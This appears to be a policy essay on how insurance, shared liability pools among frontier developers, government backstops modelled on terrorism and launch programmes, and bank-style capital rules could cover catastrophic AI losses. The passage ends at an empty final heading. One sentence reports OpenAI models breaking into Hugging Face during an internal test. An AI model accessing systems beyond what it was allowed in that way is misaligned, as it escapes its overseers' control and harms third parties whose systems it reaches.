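A car insurer can look up how often drivers like its customer crash and what the average crash costs. It multiplies the two, then adds its expenses and profit. AI insurers have few past losses to work from, and those vary enormously. They include a C$812 loss from bad advice by Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million impersonation fraud against the engineering firm Arup and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS lists all three as results of the same failure, a system confidently producing false content, but they are better seen as different risks that an insurer would begin by separating.

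Insurers can use scenarios to estimate losses from accidents that have never happened. They describe an event step by step, estimate who would be harmed and what the victims could claim, and work out how much they would have to pay under their policies. The US Treasury requires insurers to do this for terrorism every year. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centers in Virginia at about the same time as a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Insurers must estimate property damage, economic losses and disability claims. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, had estimated total losses of more than $240 billion.

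Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run and insurers already know how to estimate the damage from a blackout or an epidemic, whatever the cause. But it would estimate an event's cost, not its likelihood, and a premium depends on both.

Tests can help insurers estimate how likely losses are. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that AI is easier to study than nuclear power was at first, because engineers can cheaply attack a live model and see how often it fails, which nobody could do with a reactor. This works well for common failures but is less informative about catastrophes. A model that misbehaves in one test out of 50 may have almost no chance or a considerable chance of causing a billion-dollar accident, depending on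 where people use it. Insurers also need access to the models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not evaluate the most capable models because developers were restricting access to them.

An insurer that cannot measure danger directly uses proxies, which are easily checked facts that roughly track the danger, such as a customer's size and industry. It also adds a surcharge for its own uncertainty. Suppose three experts assess a policy with a $500 million limit and put the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.2%, 1% and 3%. Expected claims are then $1 million, $5 million or $15 million a year, averaging $7 million. An insurer that aims to spend half its premiums on claims would charge $14 million a year if it used the average, but $30 million if it used the highest estimate. The higher price is 6% of the limit, the bottom of the range that insurers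 quoted to Trout for catastrophe cover, so uncertainty alone could explain such a quote.

The price rises further when many customers could suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, total claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 100. If all 1,000 customers rely on one model whose failure would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in a typical year and $1 billion about once a century. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion on hand at all times. If its investors want 5% a year more than they could earn on safe bonds, holding that money costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims.

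### Four tests of insurers' judgment

Trout examined four kinds of risk to see how well insurers price catastrophes, and concluded that they do tolerably well with dangers they recognize but fail badly with those they don't. The main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The usual target is 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

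| Risk | Recognized, in Trout's view? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused about $60 million and $3 billion of insured losses; the cyber loss ratio that year was 32.4% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | Yes | Life insurers had planned for extra deaths and coped fairly well with COVID-19 |
| Business lost in a pandemic | No | Insurers took heavy losses from long lockdowns |
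| Reactor accidents | Yes | Premiums implied one serious accident in 400 reactor-years; the official estimate was one in 20,000 |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | No | Insurers had typically covered it at no extra charge, then faced $32.5 billion of insured losses |

The nuclear result is the most impressive. A 1992 study of actual incidents found that the probability implied by insurers' premiums was closer to the truth than the government's estimate, which was 50 times lower. But premiums usually include a surcharge for uncertainty, so they imply a higher probability than the insurers believed. The insurers may have come close partly because they were cautious, though caution is still useful in an insurer.

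The loss record of cyber insurance overstates how well insurers have priced cyber risk. Insurers kept their losses down with low limits and many exclusions for catastrophes, so they priced only the part of the risk they had agreed to bear. NotPetya also led to claims on policies written without cyberattacks in mind, and loss ratios for cyber policies don't count those claims.

Losses on cyber policies then jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout treats this as a failure to foresee the pandemic, which sent employees home to poorly protected computers. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it began before the lockdowns. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums. They already knew about ransomware, so if they misjudged it, recognizing a risk is not enough to judge it accurately when attackers keep changing their methods.

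It is also hard to say in advance which risks count as recognized. By 1993, Irish Republican Army bombings had driven reinsurers out of the British market for terrorism cover, so American insurers had eight years' warning before September 11. Many insurers thought they had excluded pandemics from their business policies, but lost when courts read the wording differently. In both cases somebody in the industry had seen the danger, but the insurers failed to take it seriously or to write a clear contract.

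Insurers overcorrected after September 11. The premium per dollar of coverage at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout fears a similar shock after an AI catastrophe, when insurers that had been covering AI risks without naming them in their policies would suddenly withdraw.

Alerting insurers to the danger beforehand would help, but they may respond by excluding it from coverage. Before 2000, when companies feared that computers would misread the new date, insurers excluded the resulting losses and also pressed customers to fix their systems. Trout's evidence therefore supports a mandate that forbids exclusions better than it supports leaving the market alone.

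### Whether insurers make customers safer

An insurer could price AI risk perfectly without reducing it. But in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often act much like regulators. Insurers lose money if they misjudge which precautions are worthwhile, so they have to work this out and check that customers take them. Trout cites the paper's examples of insurers that enforced safety codes, audited customers, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws.

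Workplaces and roads became safer while insurers were working to prevent injuries, but it is unclear how much insurers contributed. After American employers became liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Car insurers paid for crash-test ratings and campaigned for airbags, and deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century. Machines, roads, medicine and the law also improved over the same years, so the insurers' effect can't be separated out from these figures.

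Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to such claims in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that this happens often. One reason is that competitors can benefit from an insurer's safety work without paying for it, the problem Trout's single pool is meant to solve. Trout adds that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win business and helping customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

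Studies of pollution insurance suggest that insured firms sometimes pollute more where spills are small and frequent. For rare and severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from fuel tanks, insurance appears to reduce the harm. This suggests that insurance could also reduce the harm from AI catastrophes, but insurers may have no way to identify a dangerous model that is comparable to inspecting a tank for rust.

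Schwarcz and Wolff consider cyber insurance a closer but discouraging precedent for AI. Insurers lacked data because companies did not have to report most attacks. They judged customers by long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Brokers and customers resisted anything more intrusive. Insurers therefore set most premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its insurance.

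Insurers also had trouble learning which precautions worked. After an attack, they often supplied lawyers to run the investigation, and those lawyers sometimes kept the findings out of written records so that they couldn't be used in court. This protected the customer from lawsuits but left the insurer unable to tell which safeguards had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problem with AI, and recommend that governments require companies to report incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data. Illinois has since passed a law requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

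Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on a few basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Insurers can reduce risk by refusing to cover anyone without such protections, even if they don't know how large a discount the protections deserve. Trout considers the lawyers a real problem but thinks strict liability would reduce it, because a developer would gain little by hiding evidence of carelessness.

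Trout's main reply is that insurance can still limit how much a company does, as the flat premium did in the earlier example. A premium that rises with a developer's size makes growth more expensive. Suppose an insurer charges 1% of revenue. A developer considering a new product with $1 billion in sales and a $5 million profit would pay $10 million more for insurance, so it would drop the product. Trout thinks the race for market share pushes companies to release models too quickly and too widely, and that even a crude premium would slow them.

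This reply leaves most of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about precautions unchallenged, and the brake it describes is weak at current prices. A $500 million policy priced at 10% of its limit costs $50 million a year, or 1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in sales. That cost would make few products unprofitable. The premium is also based on the policy's limit, not the full harm. If a model had a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm would be $1 billion a year, 20 times the premium.

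Revenue is also a poor measure of some of the worst dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that earned the company nothing, so running the test would not have raised a premium based on sales. Computing power, which Weil suggested using, would be a better measure if it included testing as well as training. An insurer could verify it fairly easily, and a dangerous experiment would raise the developer's premium even if the developer never sold the result. But a harmless experiment of the same size would raise the premium just as much, so such a premium would slow down safe research too.

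Both sides, including Abraham and Schwarcz, agree that insurers specializing in a single industry can be quite effective at reducing losses, and mutuals account for nearly all of the best-known successes. American Nuclear Insurers is a specialist with its own engineers and no competitor. The AI market now has specialists too, but they compete with one another, and their coverage limits are small compared with the losses a catastrophe would cause.

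AIUC will be an early test of whether a specialist can do better than the cyber insurers did. It sells cover only to companies that meet its published safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. As of mid-2026, it had been selling policies for less than two years, and Leung and colleagues found no published record of how claims had developed on any AI insurance product they studied. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether these insurers' customers have fewer accidents than other companies.

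## Sharing large losses among developers and with the state

Even an insurer that judges a developer's risk perfectly pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and $5 billion of other assets, and its model causes $27 billion of harm. After the policy and assets were used up, victims would still be owed $20 billion. Some proposals would collect that money from other frontier developers, and some would have the government pay it.

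### Making rivals pay

When an American insurance company goes bankrupt, guaranty associations in the states where it did business pay its customers' claims up to a limit and charge the surviving insurers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar duty for AI. A developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first, and if it ran out of money, the other frontier developers would together owe the rest.

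Riskier developers would owe more. A formula would estimate each developer's risk from factors such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees bank deposits, already uses similar formulas to set each bank's contribution. If five developers survive in the example and their shares of the total risk are 35%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, they would owe $7 billion, $5 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion respectively.

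The developer at fault would have no more reason to be careful than before, because it loses everything it has either way. But five other companies would have a reason to prevent the accident. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, their expected payments total $200 million a year. Suppose a security program costing $60 million a year would halve the risk. It would cut the group's expected payments by $100 million a year, but the member with the largest share would save only $35 million. No single member would pay for the whole program, so they would have to agree to divide the cost.

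Friedman expects developers to make such agreements. They could commit to common safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for detecting and restraining dangerous behavior by models. Developers have little reason to invest in these tools now, because competitors can copy them. They could also form a mutual, which might offer basic cover to members that meet minimum standards and more cover to those that exceed them. Many of the largest American law firms have formed mutuals even though they compete for clients.

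A pool with few members would give each one a stronger incentive to monitor the others. Each reactor accounts for only about 1% of the nuclear industry's shared layer, so its owner gains little by monitoring another plant alone. A developer that owes 20% of a rival's unpaid damages has far more to gain. But a duty to pay does not by itself give a developer the right to inspect a rival's laboratories. Reactor owners dealt with this by making membership in their inspection body a condition of property insurance, and an AI mutual could similarly refuse to cover a developer that kept its inspectors out.

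### The nuclear sum divided by six

After a severe accident, the owners of large American reactors can owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, including the surcharge:

95 × $165.9 million = about $15.8 billion

Six AI developers would each pay about $2.6 billion to raise the same sum. If the developer that caused the accident were already bankrupt, the other five would each owe about $3.2 billion. Reactor owners also have a yearly limit on what they pay, $24.7 million per reactor, and the table gives the equivalent limit for AI developers.

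| Who pays | Most that each could owe | Most that each could owe in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 95 reactors | $166 million | $25 million |
| Six AI developers | $2.6 billion | $391 million |
| Five AI developers, after one fails | $3.2 billion | $469 million |

A developer near the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold would owe more than half of its annual revenue. Paying $391 million a year would be much easier to manage, at about 8% of revenue. But the last of the money would take almost seven years to arrive, and the pool would depend on every member staying in business that long.

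### Contagion, collusion and careful firms

One bankruptcy could cause others. An AI catastrophe might frighten investors away from the whole industry just when the surviving developers needed to raise billions of dollars. If the developer that owed $1 billion in the earlier example had only $400 million, it would fail too, and the remaining four would together owe another $600 million. State guaranty associations reduce this danger by limiting each year's charge to a small percentage of an insurer's premiums. A similar limit for AI would protect the surviving developers but make victims wait longer for compensation.

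Friedman is more concerned about the first bankruptcy. Making the developer at fault exhaust its own money before anyone else pays is the simplest way to keep it careful. But a developer that goes bankrupt might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its assets. Friedman therefore considers making rivals pay earlier, either once a judgment passes a fixed sum or when a regulator decides they should. The rescued developer might have to repay them over time and lose access to government grants. Leaving the decision to a regulator seems risky, because every large developer could argue that its research was too important to interrupt, and would take less care if it expected the regulator to agree.

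Developers that supervise each other have to communicate, which could help them fix prices or keep out newcomers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would need to be narrow, because an agreement to hold back any model that fails certain tests could shield the developers' existing products from a better one as well as protect the public. Antitrust officials could review each agreement before it took effect.

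The developers would also share an interest in defeating victims' claims. If they all had to help pay a rival's judgment, they would all save money if the court found the rival not liable or Congress weakened the law. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would lose its effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

Finally, careful developers would pay for accidents they did nothing to cause. Friedman responds that safer firms would owe less, but the formula uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure the scale of a developer's work rather than its care. If two developers trained equally large models and had equal revenue, the formula would charge them the same even if one spent $500 million a year more on safety. Adding inspection results to the formula would help. A newcomer would also object to becoming partly responsible for models that its rivals had released before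 it joined.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

If developers' combined money runs out, only the state can provide large sums. But a state that promises to pay for disasters weakens developers' financial incentive to avoid them, unless it charges developers a fee that rises with the risk they create.

The main American precedent besides nuclear power is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. After September 11, insurers stopped covering terrorism, many borrowers could no longer meet their lenders' insurance requirements, and major construction projects stopped. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the total economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 prices, of which $56 billion was the direct loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to public fear, and think insurers' retreat made it worse.

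Congress responded with a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private parties cover. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who can decline it, and the government shares large losses with the insurers.

| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism |
| Trigger | Insured losses from certified acts must exceed $200 million in a year |
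| Deductible | Each insurer first pays losses of up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines |
| Sharing | Above the deductible, the government pays 80% and the insurer 20% |
| Cap | Neither pays for insured losses beyond $100 billion in a year |
| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its payments through a surcharge on commercial policies |

Suppose an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers' deductibles come to $10 billion. The government would pay 80% of the other $20 billion, or $16 billion, and the insurers would bear $14 billion. When insurers bear less than an industry-wide threshold, the law requires the Treasury to collect 140% of the shortfall. Here that would be $22.4 billion, which is more than the government paid out.

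In a larger attack, with $100 billion of losses and $40 billion of deductibles, the government would pay $48 billion and the insurers $52 billion. If that year's threshold was $50 billion, the insurers' share would exceed it and the Treasury could choose whether to recover anything, so taxpayers are most exposed when losses are largest.

The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this protection, and the later surcharge falls on commercial policyholders in general, including those who took good precautions. Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. A government can charge for a backstop, as Britain does with its terrorism pool, Pool Re, which pays the government for its guarantee.

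According to *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026), no certified attack has ever triggered the American terrorism insurance program, so nobody knows how well it would pay. The program expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373–15 for a bill to extend it, according to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026). On September 28, 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a different version that would run until 2034. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the chambers then still had to settle differences over key thresholds.

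The program could already cover some AI disasters. CSIS points out that the program applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so it could help pay for the losses if terrorists used a model to shut down a power grid. It would probably not cover the losses if a model did the same thing on its own, because the law covers only acts by people who meant to coerce the public or influence the government.

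### Rocket launches

Under American space law, the amount a company must be able to pay for damage depends on the activity. Before a company launches a rocket, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss, the most harm it reasonably expects the launch to do. For harm to the public, the agency ignores losses with less than a one in ten million chance of happening. The company must be able to pay for losses up to the calculated maximum, usually through insurance, with a limit of $500 million or, if less, the most insurance available at a reasonable price. For larger losses, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 prices, which is over $3 billion today, but only if Congress provides the money. The company is responsible for any losses above that. The arrangement has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly extended.

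Launch companies pay no fee for the government's layer of coverage. The value of this subsidy depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the FAA's estimate of maximum probable loss. If a company insures the full estimated amount and the estimate is right, the government has a one in ten million chance of paying $3 billion, so the subsidy is worth $300 per launch. If the true chance is one in 1,000, it is worth $3 million.

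An AI regulator could likewise set a separate sum for each model. A developer whose model had few dangerous abilities would need less insurance than one whose model could attack computer networks, and safer design would lower the required amount. However, the sum would be hard to calculate. The FAA can simulate where debris would fall and count the people living there, but nobody has a comparable method for a model that millions of people might use or misuse. If the regulator set the sum too low, developers would be underinsured and the state would bear more of the risk.

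### Layered backstops for AI

The strongest argument for a government backstop for AI losses is that the government would probably pay after a catastrophe anyway, because it cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Trout and colleagues argue that this implicit guarantee already encourages risk-taking, and that an explicit one would let the government demand something in return, such as better security, more transparency or regular payments from developers. The government could also give insurers summary scores that no private evaluator could produce, based on its classified tests of whether models help people make weapons.

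*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of coverage. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest risks. Officials could demand safer practices through the scheme's eligibility criteria, which they could change as the technology developed.

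The role Stetler gives the pool may weaken developers' incentives to police one another. Reactor owners do this because they share the cost of severe accidents. If AI developers share only recurring losses, and the government covers catastrophic losses beyond private insurance, they have much less reason to worry about a rival's most dangerous experiment. A better design would make the pool pay part of the cost of every catastrophe before taxpayers paid anything.

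Stetler's precedents also include federal flood insurance, which is partly a warning. The government charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt. Developers could press for similarly low prices, especially if lawmakers saw cheap insurance as a way to compete with China.

Under Gregory Allen's plan for CSIS, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry pool would pay perhaps the next few tens of billions, and the federal government would pay above that. CSIS takes the private and pool amounts from a sketch by Trout and colleagues. If the pool held $20 billion, six developers sharing it equally would each owe about $3.3 billion.

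Allen proposes preparing the backstop in stages. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, and regulators would map which losses businesses can't insure. Congress would need this information to decide whether to create a backstop and how large it should be. The law would also have to say which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. Allen cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of claims. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

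Allen argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers cover AI well, because it would never pay out. The government would then make no payments, but it would still bear the risk of having to. A 0.5% chance each year of a $40 billion payment has an expected cost of $200 million a year, even if decades pass without a claim. Developers or insurers that receive the backstop for free can also take more risk as soon as it is in place.

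Developers should have to pay at least part of the industry's layer. CSIS is mainly concerned about one faulty model causing losses at thousands of businesses at once. If those businesses' insurers funded the layer, a hospital's premium would help pay for an AI developer's mistake. The insurers might sue the developer to recover the money, but developers' contracts commonly limit a customer's claims to one year's fees. The backstop would then subsidize the company best able to prevent the failure.

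Neither plan looks close to becoming law. Leung and colleagues judge that a backstop modeled on the terrorism insurance program could cover the largest losses but has the weakest political prospects in the near term, because no AI failure has yet caused enough losses at once to force Congress to act. Britain and the United States created their terrorism insurance programs only after attacks had led insurers to withdraw coverage. Congress did act on nuclear liability before any major reactor accident, but power companies in the 1950s were waiting for protection before they built reactors, whereas AI developers are already building without it.

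### Trout's compulsory indemnity

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover developers directly for the largest risks, without insurers in between. Developers would pay a fee before each large training run, and the government would pay for disasters beyond what private parties could insure. Trout wants the fee to rise with the danger because the fees in the nuclear program did little to improve safety. The nuclear regulator set each fee by multiplying the plant's power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by choosing a smaller plant.

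The program would be compulsory for any developer that trained a model using more than a set amount of "effective compute". This is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by an estimate of how efficiently they produce a capable model. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a given training run at 0.2%, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $200 million.

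The respondents would include the developers, who know the most but have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore pay everyone according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the MIT psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how other respondents will answer. An answer then earns a score:

score = ln(share of respondents who gave the answer ÷ share predicted)

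where the predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose the survey asks how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a certain disaster within five years.

| Answer | Share predicted | Share who gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 15% | 10% | −0.41 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 70% | 60% | −0.15 |
| Above 1% | 15% | 30% | +0.69 |

The method gives the highest score to the answer that is more common than respondents predicted, even when most of them chose a different one. It relies on people treating their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is above 1% expects more colleagues to share that view than experts who don't hold it would expect. That expert will therefore think the honest answer is likely to be more common than predicted and earn the most money. Respondents are also paid for accurate predictions,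 which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

Respondents profit from honesty only if they believe that most others will be honest, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. The government could also make the payments large enough to outweigh a developer's interest in a lower fee, or ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. Under the second option, developers could still lower each other's fees by all understating the risk, but each would do better by answering honestly and letting its competitors' fees rise. Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward people who reported it. Participants would also not be allowed to poll experts shortly before the survey, because the method requires their predictions to come from their own knowledge.

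The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fee schedule fixed between surveys. A developer could not train a new frontier model unless it had taken part in the latest survey. Developers would learn from the questions which dangers they had to reduce to lower their fees.

In principle, the fee is the best answer to the subsidy objection, because developers would pay the full expected cost before taking the risk. It could discourage dangerous training even if a disaster would be too large for the government to compensate anyone. In practice, its fairness depends on the survey, and honest answers can still be wrong. The scoring compares experts with one another rather than with what later happens, so if nearly all of them share a mistaken view, it will reward them for reporting it truthfully.

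The fee might also fail to reward developers for being careful. Trout recommends basing it on effective compute, and the sample survey question asks about a model trained with a given amount of compute. A careful developer and a careless one would then pay the same for equally large training runs, much like the nuclear operators that Trout criticizes. Setting a separate fee for each developer would fix this, but outside experts would need to know how each company protected and tested its models. Ignoring a developer's answers about itself would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also discard some of the best information. In 2025, Trout wrote that such methods for setting government premiums, including prediction markets, still needed considerable work.

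Weil has suggested relying on courts instead. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. This would need no survey, and a developer would pay only after its conduct had harmed somebody. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely the accident was related to the possible catastrophe, that the awards might violate constitutional limits, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety.

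### Spending the fees on research

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research. A method for preventing models from helping to make weapons could benefit every developer, so each would prefer that another paid for it. The government would address this with quadratic financing, in which the total funding for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

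total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the amounts that each contributor gives. If five developers give $1 million each to a project, it receives $25 million, of which the government supplies $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million to a project that interests nobody else, the government adds nothing. Public money therefore goes mainly to research that several developers find useful, and officials don't have to judge its technical merits.

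Developers could cheat under this formula. A developer that secretly divided its $5 million among five apparently separate contributors would turn it into $25 million. Several developers could also agree to support each other's favorite projects, which would be easier in an industry with so few developers. Trout accepts that the program would need defenses against both kinds of cheating. It would also need a limit on the government's contributions, because the formula allows them to exceed the fees the program collects.

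Such research could eventually make the indemnity less necessary. Trout would give the program an expiry date or shift more of the risk to developers once they could manage it, much as Congress began doing with reactor owners in 1975.

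## Capital requirements on the model of banking

A capital requirement would make a developer's owners put more of their own money at risk, whereas insurance, shared pools and government backstops use other people's money to pay the developer's victims. Banks face the most detailed rules of this kind, and two proposals from July 2026 adapt them to frontier AI.

### How capital absorbs a loss

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets that owes $94 billion to depositors and other lenders has $6 billion of capital. If borrowers default on $1 billion of loans, the bank's assets shrink to $99 billion. It still owes $94 billion, so its capital falls to $5 billion. Depositors are safe until total losses exceed $6 billion.

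Some assets are more likely to lose value than others, so regulators multiply each one by a risk weight before comparing the total with the bank's capital:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Suppose the bank has $30 billion of cash and government bonds with a weight of zero, $40 billion of mortgages at 50% and $30 billion of business loans at 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are:

(0% × $30 billion) + (50% × $40 billion) + (100% × $30 billion) = $50 billion

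Its capital ratio is therefore $6 billion ÷ $50 billion, or 12%.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators, sets international minimum capital requirements that each country writes into its own rules. The current version, Basel III, followed the 2008 financial crisis. It relies mainly on common equity, which is roughly what shareholders paid for their shares plus the profits the bank has kept. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the layers of these requirements.

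| Layer of common equity | Share of risk-weighted assets | If the bank falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | Regulators treat the bank as failing |
| Conservation buffer | 2.5% | Limits on paying profits to shareholders |
| Countercyclical buffer, which regulators raise in credit booms | Usually 0% to 2.5% | The same limits |
| Surcharge for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system | 1% to 3.5% | The same limits |

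Banks must also meet minimums of 6% and 8%, which count some preferred shares and long-term debt as well as common equity. Suppose the bank in the example has issued enough of these to meet both minimums, and faces a 1.5% surcharge but no countercyclical buffer. It then needs common equity of 8.5%. The next table shows what happens as its business loans go bad.

| Total loss | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Ratio | Result |
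|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 billion | $50.0 billion | 12.0% | No restrictions |
| $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $47.5 billion | 7.4% | Limits on dividends and share buybacks |
| $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $46.0 billion | 4.3% | Regulators take over |
| $6.0 billion | None | $44.0 billion | 0% | Nothing left to protect lenders |

Regulators step in while the bank still has $2 billion more than it owes, which gives them a chance to sell it or wind it down before depositors lose anything.

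Actual requirements are often higher than 8.5%. Baudino and colleagues collected data on 29 of the world's most important banks and found that, at the end of 2025, the average binding requirement for common equity ranged from 8.0% in Canada to 11.3% in Britain. It was 10.5% in the United States, where a buffer based on each bank's results in a simulated recession (a stress test) usually replaces the fixed 2.5% buffer.

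### Capital is not cash

A capital rule limits how much of a bank's funding can be debt. It does not require the bank to keep any money idle. People often describe capital as money that a bank has "set aside", but Kress (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Jeremy C. Kress* that this is wrong. The $6 billion in the example has gone into loans and bonds along with the depositors' money. The bank could satisfy the capital rule without holding any cash, although separate rules require it to hold some.

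The distinction matters for AI because a developer can have plenty of capital and very little cash. Many young technology companies raise most of their money by selling shares. A developer with $30 billion of assets and $10 billion of debt has capital equal to two-thirds of its assets, compared with 6% for the bank. It would already meet a bank-style ratio, even if its models could cause $100 billion of damage. A useful rule for developers would have to base the required sum on the harm they might cause.

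### When the risk weights are wrong

Risk weights give banks an incentive to buy assets that are riskier than their weights indicate. *Bank Capital Requirements* (Scott and Labonte, 2023) reports that banks bought highly rated mortgage securities before 2008 partly because they paid more than other assets with the same weight. The securities then lost far more than expected.

Suppose the bank in the example swaps its $30 billion of business loans for mortgage securities with a 20% risk weight. Its risk-weighted assets fall from $50 billion to $26 billion, so it can meet the 8.5% requirement with $2.2 billion of capital. A loss of just over 2% of its assets would then make it insolvent.

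The leverage ratio guards against this by ignoring risk weights:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

Basel III sets a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, so a bank with $100 billion in total exposures would need at least $3 billion in capital, however safe its securities looked. But the leverage ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, so a bank that had to satisfy only this ratio could earn more by holding riskier assets. Regulators use it together with the risk-weighted ratio so that each limits the damage from the other's faults.

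The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) reports that banks' average risk weights in Britain have fallen over the past decade. Their lending has become safer in some respects, but complex and opaque lending has also grown, and the Bank considers the leverage ratio especially useful for lending of that kind. A frontier model is harder to assess than any loan, so an AI capital rule would need a similar check. One option is to require a minimum amount of capital for each unit of computing power, regardless of how well a model scores on safety tests.

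### The charge for operational risk

Most bank capital covers losses on loans and investments. Banks can also lose money through fraud, computer failures, fines and lawsuits, which regulators call operational risk. Mistreatment of customers is the closest parallel in bank capital rules to the harm an AI developer might do, because it hurts other people first and reaches the bank when a court orders it to pay them.

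The Basel Committee's 2017 standard calculates the charge in two steps. The base charge depends on the size of the business, measured mainly by its income from interest, fees and trading. It is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A multiplier then adjusts for the bank's losses over the previous ten years:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss ÷ base charge)^0.8)

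The multiplier is 1 when 15 times the average yearly loss equals the base charge, and it rises with larger losses.

Suppose regulators applied the formula to a developer with $10 billion of yearly revenue, treating revenue as the measure of size and the thresholds as dollars. The base charge would be:

(12% × $1 billion) + (15% × $9 billion) = $1.47 billion

| Losses over the previous ten years | Multiplier | Capital required |
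|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | $0.8 billion |
| One $1.5 billion settlement | 1.14 | $1.7 billion |
| One $10 billion judgment | 2.10 | $3.1 billion |

A $1.5 billion settlement, the size of the one in Anthropic's copyright case, would double the requirement. But the multiplier depends on past losses, so a developer that had never caused a disaster would need the least capital, and the requirement would rise to $3.1 billion only after the $10 billion judgment. The European Union and Britain fix the multiplier at 1 for banks, so the charge depends only on a bank's size.

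The operational risk charge often has no effect even on banks. American rules make the largest banks calculate their capital requirements in two ways and satisfy both. Baudino and colleagues note that only one calculation includes operational risk, and that the other is stricter for most of these banks.

### What capital achieves

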